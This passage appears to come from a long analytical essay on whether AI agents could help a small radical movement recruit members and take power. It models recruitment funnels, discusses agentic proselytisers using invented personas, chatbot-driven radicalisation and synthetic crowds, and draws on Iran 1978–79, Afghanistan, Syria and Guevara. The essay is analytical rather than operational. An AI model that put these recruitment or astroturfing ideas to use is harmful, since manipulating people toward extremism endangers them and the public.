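An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved from 20 to 30 out of 100, which would leave nobody convinced. A person can also be convinced without joining the movement. To turn a stranger into a cadre, the movement has to make contact, hold their attention, change their beliefs and win their trust. The stranger then has to take a first real risk for the movement and stay afterwards.

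The experiments mostly measure the third of these steps. The researchers skipped the first two by recruiting participants, and they never asked anyone to break the law or give up a job.

A made-up example shows how much the other steps matter. Suppose the fifty members have their agents message a million strangers, while the members themselves approach 5,000 people they already know, a hundred each. The rates below are guesses and assume that a chatbot is exactly as convincing as a friend.

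| Step | Strangers who pass | Strangers left | Acquaintances who pass | Acquaintances left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact: the message arrives | 20% | 200,000 | 100% | 5,000 |
| Attention: they have a real conversation | 2% | 4,000 | 50% | 2,500 |
| Belief: they accept the doctrine | 5% | 200 | 5% | 125 |
| Trust: they will deal with the group in private | 25% | 50 | 80% | 100 |
| First risky act | 10% | 5 | 20% | 20 |
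| Staying for a year | 40% | 2 | 60% | 12 |

The agents recruit two members from a million strangers, while the humans recruit twelve from 5,000 acquaintances. If the chatbot were twice as convincing, the agents would recruit four.

The rates multiply, so doubling any one of them has the same effect, but some are much easier to change than others. Agents can make up for a low success rate by writing to more people, and writing to six million strangers would yield the same twelve members. The main limit on recruitment is therefore whether the messages get through. If platforms blocked nine-tenths of the messages that now arrive, the agents would recruit 0.2 members instead of two.

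The last three steps determine what kind of people the movement gets. In this example, only one in a hundred of the strangers who accept the doctrine becomes a lasting member. Sending more messages would add people to both groups but would not improve the ratio.

### The agentic proselytiser

Yeo also thinks that first contact is the bottleneck. Models can already persuade people and keep up a personal conversation. An "agentic proselytiser" would combine these abilities with planning. It would search for vulnerable people, approach them through invented personas, talk to each one for as long as necessary and move the promising ones into private groups. To do this, it would have to create and run convincing social media accounts on its own. Human recruiters could then concentrate on strategy.

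Yeo proposes banning AI agents from making first contact with humans, even for harmless purposes. Platforms would have to tie each account to a real person, and developers would have to stop their agents from opening accounts or sending unsolicited messages. The AI Village imposed a similar ban on its agents' fundraising, which may well have reduced their income.

A ban on developers' products would not bind a movement that runs its own model, so platforms would have to do most of the enforcement. The ban also would not stop a chatbot that people seek out themselves. Chail downloaded Replika himself, and the girl in Singapore already wanted to make her pledge before she made it to a chatbot. A movement could put a chatbot in its own channels for curious people to find. It would reach far fewer people that way, but they would already be interested.

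### Belonging without a group

Kunst and colleagues focus more on what happens after contact. Their framework has four stages. In the first, exposure, recommendation algorithms show a person extreme material because it holds attention. In the second, reinforcement, similar material and fake accounts make the belief seem normal. The third is integration into a group, and the fourth is violence. People can skip stages, go back or drop out.

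The paper's most original idea is "synthetic sociality", the possibility that people may soon get the approval and belonging that a radical group provides from chatbots alone. A recruiter could set this up deliberately, or a lonely person could do it by accident with a commercial companion app. The paper's example of the deliberate version is "romance-baiting" scams, in which criminals use language models to keep up long, affectionate conversations with their victims. Victims often rate the AI as more trustworthy and empathetic than the human scammers.

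The scams are probably the best evidence that a relationship by text can lead someone to make a major sacrifice, since victims hand over their savings to people they have never met. But the victims expect love or profit in return, and the scammers don't need them to stay loyal after taking their money. Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested the comparison with extremism. They also say the evidence that AI companions lead people towards violence over time is mostly anecdotal. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, similarly concludes that the evidence from 2025 and 2026 "does not prove a single causal pathway".

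The evidence is thin partly because violent extremism is so rare. Studies of YouTube and Facebook have found that recommendation algorithms have little effect on the average user, and Kunst and colleagues reply that the danger lies with a few unusual people. They could easily be right. If chatbots radicalised one user in 100,000, even an experiment as large as Hackenburg's would include, on average, fewer than one such person. That rarity also makes the claim very hard to disprove.

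The theory proposed by Kunst and colleagues suggests that AI companions may be poorly suited to building a vanguard. They point out that human groups demand compromise, obedience and shared rules, and that an accomplice may express doubt or fear. A companion that is always on the user's side removes these restraints, so the user may become more extreme. But recruits also become disciplined members by learning to compromise and obey, so someone radicalised by a companion may be dangerous yet have no practice in taking orders. Kunst and colleagues expect this kind of extremist to find confirmation of their own worldview, without any pressure to adopt a group's ideology.

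### Friends, platforms and counter-arguments

The usual objection to the idea of chatbots as recruiters is that people join radical groups through friends and relatives. Singapore's Internal Security Department says that all 17 people aged 20 or under whom it had dealt with since 2015 had radicalised themselves online. This seems to contradict the objection, but radicalising oneself is different from joining an organisation. Nine of the 17 wanted to carry out attacks, and the two teenagers described in the department's 2025 statement had online contacts but were not members of a disciplined cell. Friends may matter less for belief than they used to, but they still matter a great deal for building trust and keeping people in a group.

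The platforms are a less reliable obstacle. They remove many accounts, but Kunst and colleagues cite a study of American extremists on Telegram in which ten accounts produced 69 per cent of the overtly violent posts, so a few surviving accounts can reach a lot of people. Private conversations are even harder to police, particularly on a companion app where nobody else sees the exchange.

The same technology can also talk people out of extremism. Costello's first experiment is good evidence for this, and Chail may be an example. But a counter-extremist chatbot also has to reach people, and committed believers have little reason to talk to one. It would probably work best on people who are still undecided, who would also be the easiest for the movement's chatbots to persuade. In a statement from the University of Copenhagen (2026), Milan Obaidi, one of Kunst's co-authors, said that AI "does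 not create radicalisation out of the blue" but can strengthen it in people who are already at risk.

### Who would actually join

A movement that recruits with AI would therefore probably gain many sympathisers, an occasional lone attacker and very few disciplined members. The sympathisers would be some help, since they can repost material, give money and, in a democracy, vote. Doctrine that comes from a machine might put some of them off.

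Lone attackers could easily do a movement more harm than good. They choose their own targets and timing, and they draw police attention to a group that may be trying to stay unnoticed. The leaders Shapiro describes struggled to restrain violent members whom they knew personally. They would have no control over someone like Chail, who told his plans only to an app.

A vanguard that uses AI agents for most of its work might not need many recruits. A group of fifty would grow by 4 per cent a year if it added two members. But no existing member could vouch for these strangers, and some of the people who seemed most eager to join would be police officers. A mass party could have a newcomer hand out leaflets for a year while it decided whether to trust them. If agents already do the leaflets, the smaller group has few harmless jobs left for testing recruits, and the other jobs give access to the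 movement's records.

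## What members give besides work: the Iranian revolution of 1978–79

Most of the people who brought down the shah of Iran did no organising. They marched, stayed away from work, and in some cases were shot. An account of the movement that listed only tasks would barely include them, yet the clerics who took over the country would have had no chance without them. Iran is therefore a good test of whether AI agents could replace what followers give a movement besides their labour.

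The vanguard was a group of clerics loyal to Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, whom Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi had sent into exile in 1964. The shah had oil money, American backing, a feared secret police called SAVAK and an army of about 400,000. The sociologist Kurzman points out that the CIA was still predicting that Iran would remain stable a hundred days before the monarchy fell in February 1979.

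### Mosques and cassettes

Khomeini's supporters had a network across thousands of mosques. Vakili-Zad, in *Organization, Leadership and Revolution*, explains that the regime had silenced most of its other opponents. The radicals took over most of the mosques during the revolt, so the network was partly a result of the uprising, and the clerics did not start with a complete party organisation. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation*, found that many leading clerics kept on good terms with the regime and chased protesters out of their mosques.

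*Organizational Opportunity and Social Movement Mobilization* (Kurzman 2011) compares several religious organisations by what their leaders think of the cause and how much authority those leaders have. An AI agent could have identified the sympathetic preachers and written to all of them, but it could not have sat in an unsympathetic preacher's congregation and helped to push him aside.

Distributing the cassettes was already much closer to work a machine could do. Khomeini's supporters recorded his speeches, some of them over the telephone from France, and made thousands of copies. AI agents could have added transcripts and translations and answered listeners' questions. But the tapes also worked because people knew Khomeini's voice, which few could have faked in 1978. With today's voice cloning, SAVAK could have released a fake sermon calling off the next march. Listeners would have needed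 somebody they trusted to tell them which tape was real.

### The fortieth day

In January 1978, after a newspaper article insulted Khomeini, theology students protested in the holy city of Qom, and the police killed some of them. Shia Muslims hold a memorial on the fortieth day after a death, so opponents of the shah gathered in a dozen cities on 18 February. In Tabriz, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a police officer shot a teenage protester, and the crowd attacked police stations, luxury hotels and cinemas. The deaths in Tabriz led to another round of memorials on 29 March, and the deaths in March led to another in May.

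Suber (2020), in *Iran's Protest Movement in 1978*, counted 326 protests in 86 cities over 13 months. He used mainly Western news reports, so the real number was probably higher. He thinks government violence helped increase resistance. But the cycle was not automatic. In June, moderate clerics asked mourners to stay off the streets, and that fortieth day passed without bloodshed.

People came to the memorial gatherings because someone had died. Software could easily have tracked the dates and told every town where to meet, but if the police had seized a server full of AI agents, the movement would have lost some equipment and nobody would have held a memorial for it.

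### The oil strike

On 8 September, which Iranians call Black Friday, soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran's Jaleh Square. The government counted 87 dead that day and the opposition claimed thousands. A later count by the Iranian researcher Emadeddin Baghi was close to the government's. On 9 September, about 700 workers at the Tehran oil refinery went on strike. By late October, strikes had closed much of the oil industry, along with banks, railways, ports and ministries. Oil production fell from about six million barrels a day to about one and a half million.

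The government imposed martial law on the main oil province and arrested the strike committee. Workers returned to work in November, but said they would produce only enough for Iranians' own use and essential imports. They walked out again in December.

AI agents could have run the strike fund and passed messages between refineries, but they could not have gone on strike themselves, because the shah did not depend on them. Automation would have been far more useful to the shah, who could have used it to replace some of the 30,000 oil workers.

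### The December marches

The biggest marches took place on 10 and 11 December, the holiest days of the Shia mourning month of Muharram. Nobody knows how many people came. The CIA's *Opposition Demonstrations in Iran* (1978), a memo written ten days later, says as many as a million marched in Tehran. Suber cites an estimate of over two million for the largest Tehran protest of the period, which would have been close to half the city. WikiShia's *Tasu'a and Ashura Marches of 1978 in Tehran*, which openly supports Khomeini, ranks them among the largest marches of the revolution.

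The highest turnout figures are for the whole country. Time's *Muharram Protests in Iran, 1978* (2011) puts the number of marchers at six to nine million, or roughly 10 per cent of the population. But Iran had about 36 million people, so six to nine million would have been 17 to 25 per cent, and one of the two figures must be wrong.

The Polish journalist Ryszard Kapuściński watched a march in Tehran that took eight hours to pass (Taipei Times, 2022). A dense, steadily moving crowd passes at about one person per second for each metre of the street's width. On a street 30 metres wide, that makes about 108,000 people an hour, or 860,000 in eight hours. If the December marches were similar, this rough calculation makes the CIA's figure of one million more plausible than two million, though people may have used several streets, which would raise the total.

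The CIA was also impressed by the organisation. People gathered in small groups at their local mosques and then joined the main route, following leaders with megaphones or loudspeakers on minibuses. Marshals provided food and drink, looked after lost children, ran a lost-and-found and handed out change for phone calls. In its memo, the CIA inferred that the marches were well organised because the men who led each neighbourhood's religious processions every year were in charge.

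AI agents could have planned the routes and worked out how much water to bring, but people already knew the neighbourhood leaders and were used to walking behind them. The secular National Front had well-known politicians and could issue as many statements as it liked, but the CIA found that it had no mass following of its own and no real ability to organise a large march. A movement of fifty people with 10,000 agents would probably write better statements but otherwise be in much the same position.

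### The army stays in barracks

The shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, and Khomeini returned on 1 February. Many soldiers were conscripts with relatives and neighbours in the crowds, and desertions were rising. On 9 February air force technicians at a Tehran base mutinied and fought the Imperial Guard, and armed civilians joined them. Two days later the senior commanders declared the army neutral and ordered the troops back to barracks, which brought down the shah's last government.

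AI agents could have written to every conscript in the country by name, and some of the letters might have worked, but even good letters would have depended on there being a real crowd in the streets. The soldiers were being asked to shoot people they could see, and their commanders had watched months of marches and strikes and could guess what a crackdown would involve.

### What numbers do

The political scientist James DeNardo argued in *Power in Numbers* (1985) that the disruption a protest causes depends heavily on how many people take part. If the crowd includes the workers, production stops. A large crowd is also harder to repress, because a government can jail 500 people much more easily than a million.

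A third effect is on people who have stayed at home. The economist Timur Kuran pointed out that people who hate a government often hide it, so nobody knows how many others feel the same. A small change in one person's willingness to protest, invisible from outside, can produce a revolution. In an example from his article *Now Out of Never* (1991), ten people will each protest once a certain share of the group is already protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests alone, which makes 10 per cent, and nobody follows. If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, that person joins, which makes 20 per cent and brings in the third, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

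Kurzman's interviews with Iranians partly fit this. A cement worker said he spoke up once he was certain that the people were not for the shah. But Kurzman argues that many Iranians had no hidden wish to overthrow the shah until the revolt was under way. Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal, said in early September that he did not believe religious scholars could run a government, and soon afterwards allied himself with Khomeini. I don't need to choose between these accounts here, because in both, people joined when they expected many others to join.

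The best-known evidence on how the number of participants affects a campaign's success comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the armed ones, and Chenoweth and Stephan attributed much of the difference to the nonviolent campaigns' larger and more varied membership. Chenoweth later formulated what became known as the 3.5 per cent rule, after noticing that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak.

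In Iran, 3.5 per cent of the population was about 1.3 million people. Suber concludes that more people than that took part in the revolution. This seems right even using the CIA's figure for Tehran, because hundreds of thousands also marched in other cities.

The rule is weaker than its name suggests. Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, where movements passed the threshold but failed. Most successful campaigns never reached the threshold. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since people prefer to join a movement that already looks likely to win.

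Big movements have also been losing more often. By Chenoweth's count in 2020, about a third of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with almost two thirds in the 1990s. Their average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population to 1.3 per cent. In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), Chenoweth also blames governments that have learned from each other. These governments teach soldiers that protesters work for foreign enemies, pay off their inner circle and split up the security forces so they cannot all defect together.

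Chenoweth thinks AI could help movements respond, for example by mapping who supports a regime, drafting legal papers or testing a plan before anyone risks arrest. These are all jobs for a movement's staff, and using AI for them doesn't add people to the crowd.

### Who can speak for the faith

A movement also needs legitimacy, meaning that people accept its claim to speak for a nation, a class or a faith. Khomeini had plenty of it, and it came from the crowds who carried his picture and chanted his name rather than from his rank. After December it was difficult for anyone to argue that he spoke only for himself. The Middle East Institute lists the idea that he was the true leader of the Shia faithful among the revolution's founding myths, and other senior clerics had at least as good a claim to that role.

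Baele and Brace (2024), in *AI Extremism*, describe two ways AI could damage such a claim. The "legitimacy hazard" is the risk that followers discover that a supposed religious or ideological authority has been passing off machine-made texts as genuine. "Authenticity depletion" happens more gradually, as a group that relies too much on synthetic material starts to look hollow, even to followers who do not care about anyone's credentials. The two overlap a good deal, and both are predictions, since Baele and Brace do not measure how many followers a group loses.

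Baele and Brace expect sensible groups to keep humans for religious rulings and poetry, and to use AI for magazines and supporters' social media accounts. A group that is losing ground may take more risks. Supporters of Muhammad Qasim, an Islamist preacher, went much further, releasing videos in which the cloned voices of well-known Islamic scholars endorsed him as the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect. The campaign's three main hashtags got over 540 million views on TikTok, but Baele and Brace think it lost legitimacy and authenticity in the process.

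The scholars' names carried weight because the scholars had spent decades earning their reputations. An endorsement from 10,000 AI agents carries no more weight than the word of whoever runs them.

### Sacrifice as a screen

Strict religious groups often demand things that appear to do nobody any good, such as wearing odd clothes, staying celibate or giving up alcohol. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) that these demands deter free riders. Members of a religious group benefit from each other's effort, so the group attracts people who enjoy the company and contribute little. Leaders can't measure sincerity, but they can demand a sacrifice that only a sincere person would think worthwhile.

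In a made-up example, half of the people who want to join a group are sincere and would work ten hours a week for it. The other half would do nothing. Each hour of average effort is worth 10 points to a sincere member and 4 to an insincere one, and a member who works ten hours loses 30 points. The group then starts demanding a sacrifice that takes 45 points from every member.

| | Sincere joiner | Insincere joiner |
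|---|---|---|
| **No sacrifice: everyone joins, average effort 5 hours** | | |
| Benefit | 50 | 20 |
| Cost of work | 30 | 0 |
| Net gain | 20 | 20 |
| **Sacrifice of 45: average effort 10 hours if only the sincere join** | | |
| Benefit | 100 | 40 |
| Cost of work | 30 | 0 |
| Cost of sacrifice | 45 | 45 |
| Net gain | 25 | −5 |

The sacrifice keeps insincere people away and leaves sincere members better off than before, even though it produces nothing itself. Iannaccone adds that people who have given up outside friends and pleasures have less to do elsewhere, so they put more into the group.

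The screen doesn't keep out an informant whose police salary is worth more than 5 points, because he will still make the sacrifice. Malinovsky did roughly this among the Bolsheviks.

AI agents would make insincere people harder to keep out. Suppose the agents add the equivalent of five hours' work per member. The first insincere person to join would then get 60 points of benefit for a sacrifice of 45, so the leaders would have to demand a sacrifice of more than 60 to deter such people. The leaders might not mind a few idlers if agents did the work, but in a small group an idler could still read the files.

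In 2003, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested the theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted the sacrifices each one required of its members, such as giving up tobacco, meat or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer. In secular communes the number made no clear difference, which weakens the case for applying the theory to a party like the Bolsheviks. It is also possible that communes with better prospects were able to demand more of their members.

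In Iran, the sacrifices probably mattered most early on. People who went back to the streets after Black Friday knew that soldiers might shoot them, and some wore white burial shrouds to show they were ready to die. Anyone watching could conclude that they meant it, and their courage helped to draw larger crowds later. By December the risk was lower, because the crowds were enormous and the government had agreed to let the main marches go ahead. One demonstrator told researchers that people were no longer afraid after September.

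An AI agent has no life to risk or career to give up. It can announce that it is ready to die for the cause, but its owner could make 10,000 agents announce the same thing with one instruction. Onlookers therefore learn nothing about anyone's commitment, and at most learn that the owner can pay for the computing.

### When organising gets cheap

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci compares recent protest movements, in which technology has removed much of the labour, with the American civil rights movement. The 1963 March on Washington took about six months to organise and required buses, food and a sound system for some 250,000 people. By the end, the organisers had a team that could make decisions together. Politicians could also see that the organisers could probably do other difficult things, such as run a boycott or turn out voters.

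In 2013, protesters filled Gezi Park in Istanbul within days, largely by using social media. When the government offered talks, they had no accepted leaders and no settled way of making decisions. Tufekci argues that a big crowd used to form only after long organising, but may now form when that organising has barely begun. Governments have noticed this and may wait for protesters to go home.

The Iranian marches were an example of slow organizing. The marshals and procession leaders had years of practice, and the strike committees could hold out, return to work and walk out again. A movement that handed the preparation to AI agents would lose that practice, as it would with Lenin's newspaper.

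Chenoweth is more hopeful, and suggests people freed from producing content could spend the time on strategy. Both views could be right, depending on which work the agents take over. An activist probably learns much more from running a lost-and-found for a million people than from writing the fortieth version of a post.

### Counterfeit crowds

AI agents can't join a crowd, but perhaps they can fake one. In late 1978 Iranians shouted "God is great" from their rooftops at night, and General Azhari, the shah's prime minister, said the noise came from tape recorders. His claim was not completely implausible, since the CIA memo mentions recordings of street fighting that added to the sense of crisis after dark. Marchers answered him by chanting that tapes have no legs.

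Kuran's example suggests why a fake crowd might still work. Only one of the original ten people is protesting. If the others wrongly believe that two are, the second and third people join. The deception only has to last until then, because three people are now really protesting. That brings in the fourth, and the revolt grows to nine.

Baele and Brace call a small version of this "platform boosting", the use of synthetic members to make a forum or channel look popular. This happened more or less by accident in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a bot on a racist forum's posts and released it there. Regular users could not understand why the forum had become so busy.

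Public consultations are an easier target, because officials usually see only text. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, submitted 1,001 computer-written comments on an Idaho health-care plan to a US government website. They made up more than half of the comments, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew them.

A less innocent case followed in 2025, when the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas heaters. Its board narrowly rejected the plan. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments had come through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. Agency staff had discovered a problem only when they contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written. That doesn't show that most of the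 comments were fake or that they decided the vote.

In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow the Islamic Republic. The network had been most active since January. While Israel was bombing Tehran's Evin prison in June, the network posted an AI-generated video that appeared to show the strike. The operation was exposed partly by the accounts' coordinated behaviour, the suspiciously quick release of the video and visual errors in it. Citizen Lab thought an Israeli government agency or a contractor was the most likely operator.

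Some of the posts got tens of thousands of views, but real users engaged with them very little, and no uprising followed that summer. Fifty accounts are a small test, and a larger network with better videos might do more. It would still have to persuade people to take a risk that they can partly check for themselves. Unlike people emailing an agency, who never see the other senders, people deciding whether to march can look out of the window or ring a cousin across town. Kurzman describes Iranians in 1978 constantly asking family, friends and strangers what they planned to do.

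Fake support may also make real support less convincing. A government that can point to one network of false accounts has a better excuse for dismissing genuine opponents online, and officials who have received 20,000 doubtful emails may pay less attention to the next 20,000. A movement that wanted to prove its support would then have to rely even more on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a strike that stops oil production.

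## State collapse: Kabul in 2021 and Damascus in 2024

The shah's army returned to barracks after a year of protests by millions. Two religious movements have since beaten larger armies without mass protests. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian Islamist group, took Damascus on 8 December 2024. In both countries, most government soldiers stopped fighting within days. A small vanguard might hope for a similar collapse, so it matters whether these movements caused the collapses or were just ready for them.

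### The Afghan army on paper and in the field

The Taliban ruled Afghanistan until the American invasion of 2001, then fought the US-backed republic that replaced them. On paper, the republic had 352,000 soldiers and police. Schroden (2021), in *Afghanistan's Security Forces Versus the Taliban*, estimated how many of them could fight on a given day. The government had filled only about 289,000 of the posts. Without those who did office work, were ill or were on leave, it had about 96,000 soldiers and 83,000 police. The Taliban had roughly 60,000 core fighters and 90,000 local militiamen. The government's advantage in people who could fight was therefore about 1.2 to one, much smaller than the almost six to one that people often got by comparing 352,000 with 60,000.

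The Afghan government may have had far fewer troops than the 300,000 on its books. Khalid Payenda, its last finance minister, claimed that at least 80 per cent of them were "ghosts", whose pay went to commanders and officials. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army in Helmand province, said a computerised payroll had mostly solved this problem in the army. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), reports both views. SIGAR's own audit of 175,195 payroll records found about 8,100 duplicate or invalid identity numbers, less than 5 per cent. But such an audit can't detect a man with a valid number who has gone home. One official reportedly believed 14,000 police were defending the city of Kandahar until he learned, shortly before the collapse, that there were 700.

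### Surrender by telephone

Schroden's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* (2021) argues that the Afghan army's collapse took months, if not years, although General Mark Milley, the top US officer, said nobody had seen signs that it would happen in 11 days. The government controlled 217 of the country's 407 districts in November 2017 and only 129 by April 2021, when President Biden announced that all US troops would leave. The Taliban had already surrounded 15 of the 34 provincial capitals. In May, with most of the withdrawal still to come, government forces negotiated the surrender of 26 outposts and bases.

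Many of these surrenders followed the same pattern. Taliban fighters cut the roads to an outpost and waited for its food and ammunition to run low. Then a Taliban committee or commander telephoned the officer in charge and offered to spare his men if they handed over their weapons. One district police chief got more than ten such calls before he gave in. Village elders carried the same offer in person. In Laghman province they told the defenders of seven outposts, correctly, that no reinforcements were coming. At least 120 men gave up their weapons and left safely.

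The Taliban also spread a false story that the United States had secretly agreed to give them certain districts. The story was easy to believe because the Americans had negotiated their withdrawal in secret and without the Afghan government. A former official told SIGAR that police who had gone unpaid for months accepted some travel money and left, and that nearby soldiers ran too because they assumed the police had made a deal and feared a massacre. Each departure made the next more likely, as in Kuran's chain of protesters. The Taliban took 33 of the 34 provinces in the ten days from 6 August.

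SIGAR names six short-term causes of the collapse:

- The decision to withdraw destroyed the army's morale.
- The United States cut back its airstrikes, which had numbered 7,423 in 2019.
- The army could not supply itself or repair most of its aircraft, and three quarters of the American-contracted mechanics left between April and June 2021.
- President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists from his own ethnic group.
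- His government had no national security plan until late July.
- The Taliban exploited all of these weaknesses.

Many of the witnesses were former officials with good reasons to blame Ghani or Washington, and the US defence and state departments mostly declined to help. Still, only the last of the six causes is something the Taliban did in those months, although their twenty years of fighting were a large part of why the Americans left. The Taliban were also much larger than a small vanguard, with perhaps 200,000 people in total, shelter in Pakistan, and enough recruits to replace thousands of dead each year.

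### Eleven days in Syria

HTS began in 2012 as a branch of the Islamic State of Iraq, broke with it in 2013 and left al-Qaeda in 2016. By 2024 it ruled much of Idlib province in north-west Syria. Estimates of its strength ranged from about 10,000 to 30,000 fighters. President Bashar al-Assad's army had numbered around half a million at the start of the civil war in 2011, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army*. By 2024 it had perhaps 130,000 soldiers on paper.

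HTS and its allies attacked on 27 November. They were inside Aleppo, Syria's second city, by 29 November. They took Hama on 5 December and entered Damascus on 8 December, nine days after reaching Aleppo.

The army they faced was in a terrible state. Lead Pakistan's *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* describes one conscript's outpost near Idlib that should have had nine soldiers but had three, because the others had bribed officers to excuse them from duty. The officers did not trust one of the remaining three with a gun. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also reports embezzled pay, dismal food and officers who commanded from the rear.

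Foreign allies had rescued Assad before, but Russia was now busy in Ukraine. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* describes how Israel had killed many senior Iranian officers in Syria and nearly all the top commanders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad.

Some units did fight. Syria Revisited's *Those Who Fought and Those Who Fled* used death notices and videos to trace them and confirmed that more than 180 soldiers were killed around Aleppo and more than 130 around Hama. Defenders of the town of Saraqib beat back several assaults. But the retreat from Idlib took less than a day, and the high command apparently sent no regular units north from the rest of the country.

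### Was Assad pushed?

Belhadj Klaz, a researcher in Geneva, argues that the Assad regime collapsed by itself rather than being toppled. Zelin (2024), in *The Patient Efforts Behind Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Success in Aleppo*, thinks this kind of explanation leaves out years of preparation. HTS opened a military college in 2021 to turn various rebel bands into one army. It had also backed a civilian "Salvation Government" in Idlib since 2017. That government had its own ministries and an emergency committee, which was first set up for Covid and used again after the 2023 earthquake.

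The Salvation Government reactivated this committee as soon as the offensive began, to organise medical care and bread in Idlib. After Aleppo fell, the committee had Idlib's bakeries send 100,000 loaves to the city and sent cleaners to clear the rubble. HTS's checkpoint staff took up posts the day after the fighters entered Aleppo. Another office, which encouraged defections, used drones to drop cards with phone numbers for soldiers who wanted to change sides. HTS also used drones as weapons, but GNET thinks they mattered less than the group's professional training and the regime's weakness.

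Southern Syria provides a rough test of the two explanations. Former rebels and other locals who had not been through HTS's college drove the army out of two whole provinces in about a day. So the army was weak enough to lose to amateurs, at least once soldiers had heard the news from the north and decided the regime was finished. HTS's preparation probably mattered most in the first few days, when it had to take Aleppo from units that fought back, and again afterwards, when it had to get bread to people.

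### Do revolutionaries make revolutions?

Belhadj Klaz's view resembles the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), she compared France, Russia and China, and argued that revolutionaries had not created the crises that brought them to power. Each old regime faced stronger rivals abroad and needed more money and soldiers to compete. Its landowning class blocked the necessary reforms, or the regime lost a war before it could complete them. The army and administration then broke down, peasants revolted, and organised revolutionaries built a new state in place of the old one.

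Afghanistan and Syria fit the part of Skocpol's theory about foreign powers, though their governments lost the support of foreign protectors rather than losing a competition with rivals. Iran fits less well, because the shah's army had not lost a war and a mass movement did much to break his state. Skocpol accepted in a 1982 article that the Iranian revolution had been deliberately made.

If states mostly fail for their own reasons, a movement would want to know in advance which ones will. Jack Goldstone and colleagues tried to forecast this in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), which covers civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar crises from 1955 to 2003. Their model needs only four variables:

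- the type of regime
- infant mortality, a rough measure of poverty and bad government
- whether at least four neighbouring countries have armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminates against a minority

A forecasting model distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable two years in advance, with over 80 per cent accuracy. Regime type was the strongest predictor. Partial democracies where rival factions fight for total control were at the greatest risk.

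This accuracy is less useful than it sounds because such crises are rare. Suppose that three of 160 countries are heading for one, and the model correctly classifies 80 per cent of those three and 80 per cent of the rest. It would flag two or three of the right countries and about 31 wrong ones. The model also predicts only the start of a crisis. Afghanistan and Syria had already been at war for years, so it could not have predicted when either government would fall.

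### Guevara's fifty

Che Guevara wrote in 1960 that revolutionaries need not wait for a crisis, because an uprising could itself create the conditions for revolution. The French philosopher Régis Debray developed the idea in *Revolution in the Revolution?* (1967). On his theory, a small armed nucleus, which he called a *foco*, could start a revolution, and fifty committed people could be enough. They would set themselves up in remote country and win a few small battles. Peasants would see that the army could be beaten and would join, and the guerrilla force would grow into the revolution's political leadership as well as its army.

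His model was Cuba. About 20 of the 82 men who landed there with Fidel Castro in December 1956 regrouped in the mountains, and the dictator Fulgencio Batista fled two years later. But Castro also had networks in the cities that sent him recruits, money and weapons. The United States stopped arming Batista in March 1958, and by the end much of the Cuban army no longer wanted to fight.

Guevara tried again in Bolivia from November 1966, with about fifty fighters. No local peasants joined him. Many Bolivian peasants already had land from a reform in 1953, and the president, René Barrientos, was popular in the countryside. The Bolivian Communist Party refused to put its people under Guevara's command. His men had studied Quechua, but many of the people around them spoke Guaraní. US-trained soldiers captured him on 8 October 1967, and the army shot him the next day. Similar bands had already failed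 in Argentina and Peru, so bad luck alone does not explain his defeat.

AI could quickly have enabled Guevara to explain the revolution in fluent Guaraní, but his listeners would still have had no good reason to risk their lives for it.

### What AI could add

AI might help a small movement notice a state collapse, exploit it, govern after it, or cause it. The grades below (strong, moderate or weak) rate the evidence that each kind of help would bring such a movement closer to power.

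The case for using AI agents to notice a coming collapse is weak. They could read soldiers' complaints on a huge scale, and on the first day of the Syrian offensive, one army complaint page carried a report that three regiments had fallen in less than an hour. But it is much easier to see that an army is weak than to know when it will collapse, because soldiers often don't know that they will flee until the unit next to them does. Schroden gave the Taliban a slight military advantage in January 2021, and in August he was still "legitimately shocked" by how fast the cities fell.

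**AI agents would be much more useful for arranging surrenders to a movement that has an army.** Agents could call every outpost commander in the country on the same evening, in the right dialect, and keep track of every promise. The Taliban and HTS both did this sort of work by hand. But the Afghan commanders gave in because armed men had surrounded them and elders they knew had vouched for the offer. A movement of fifty people could use agents to make the calls, but it would not have enough fighters to surround the outposts.

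**Supplying administrators (moderate).** SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) found that the Taliban put their own members in many senior posts but kept most lower-ranking civil servants, so they did not need a complete replacement staff. HTS brought ministers from Idlib and inherited the existing public payroll. Its finance minister said in January 2025 that 1.3 million people were on the payroll but only about 900,000 came to work. AI agents could help find the other 400,000 names, and could give a movement without HTS's years of practice some of its administrative skills. But agents would have struggled in Damascus because the state supplied only a few hours of electricity a day.

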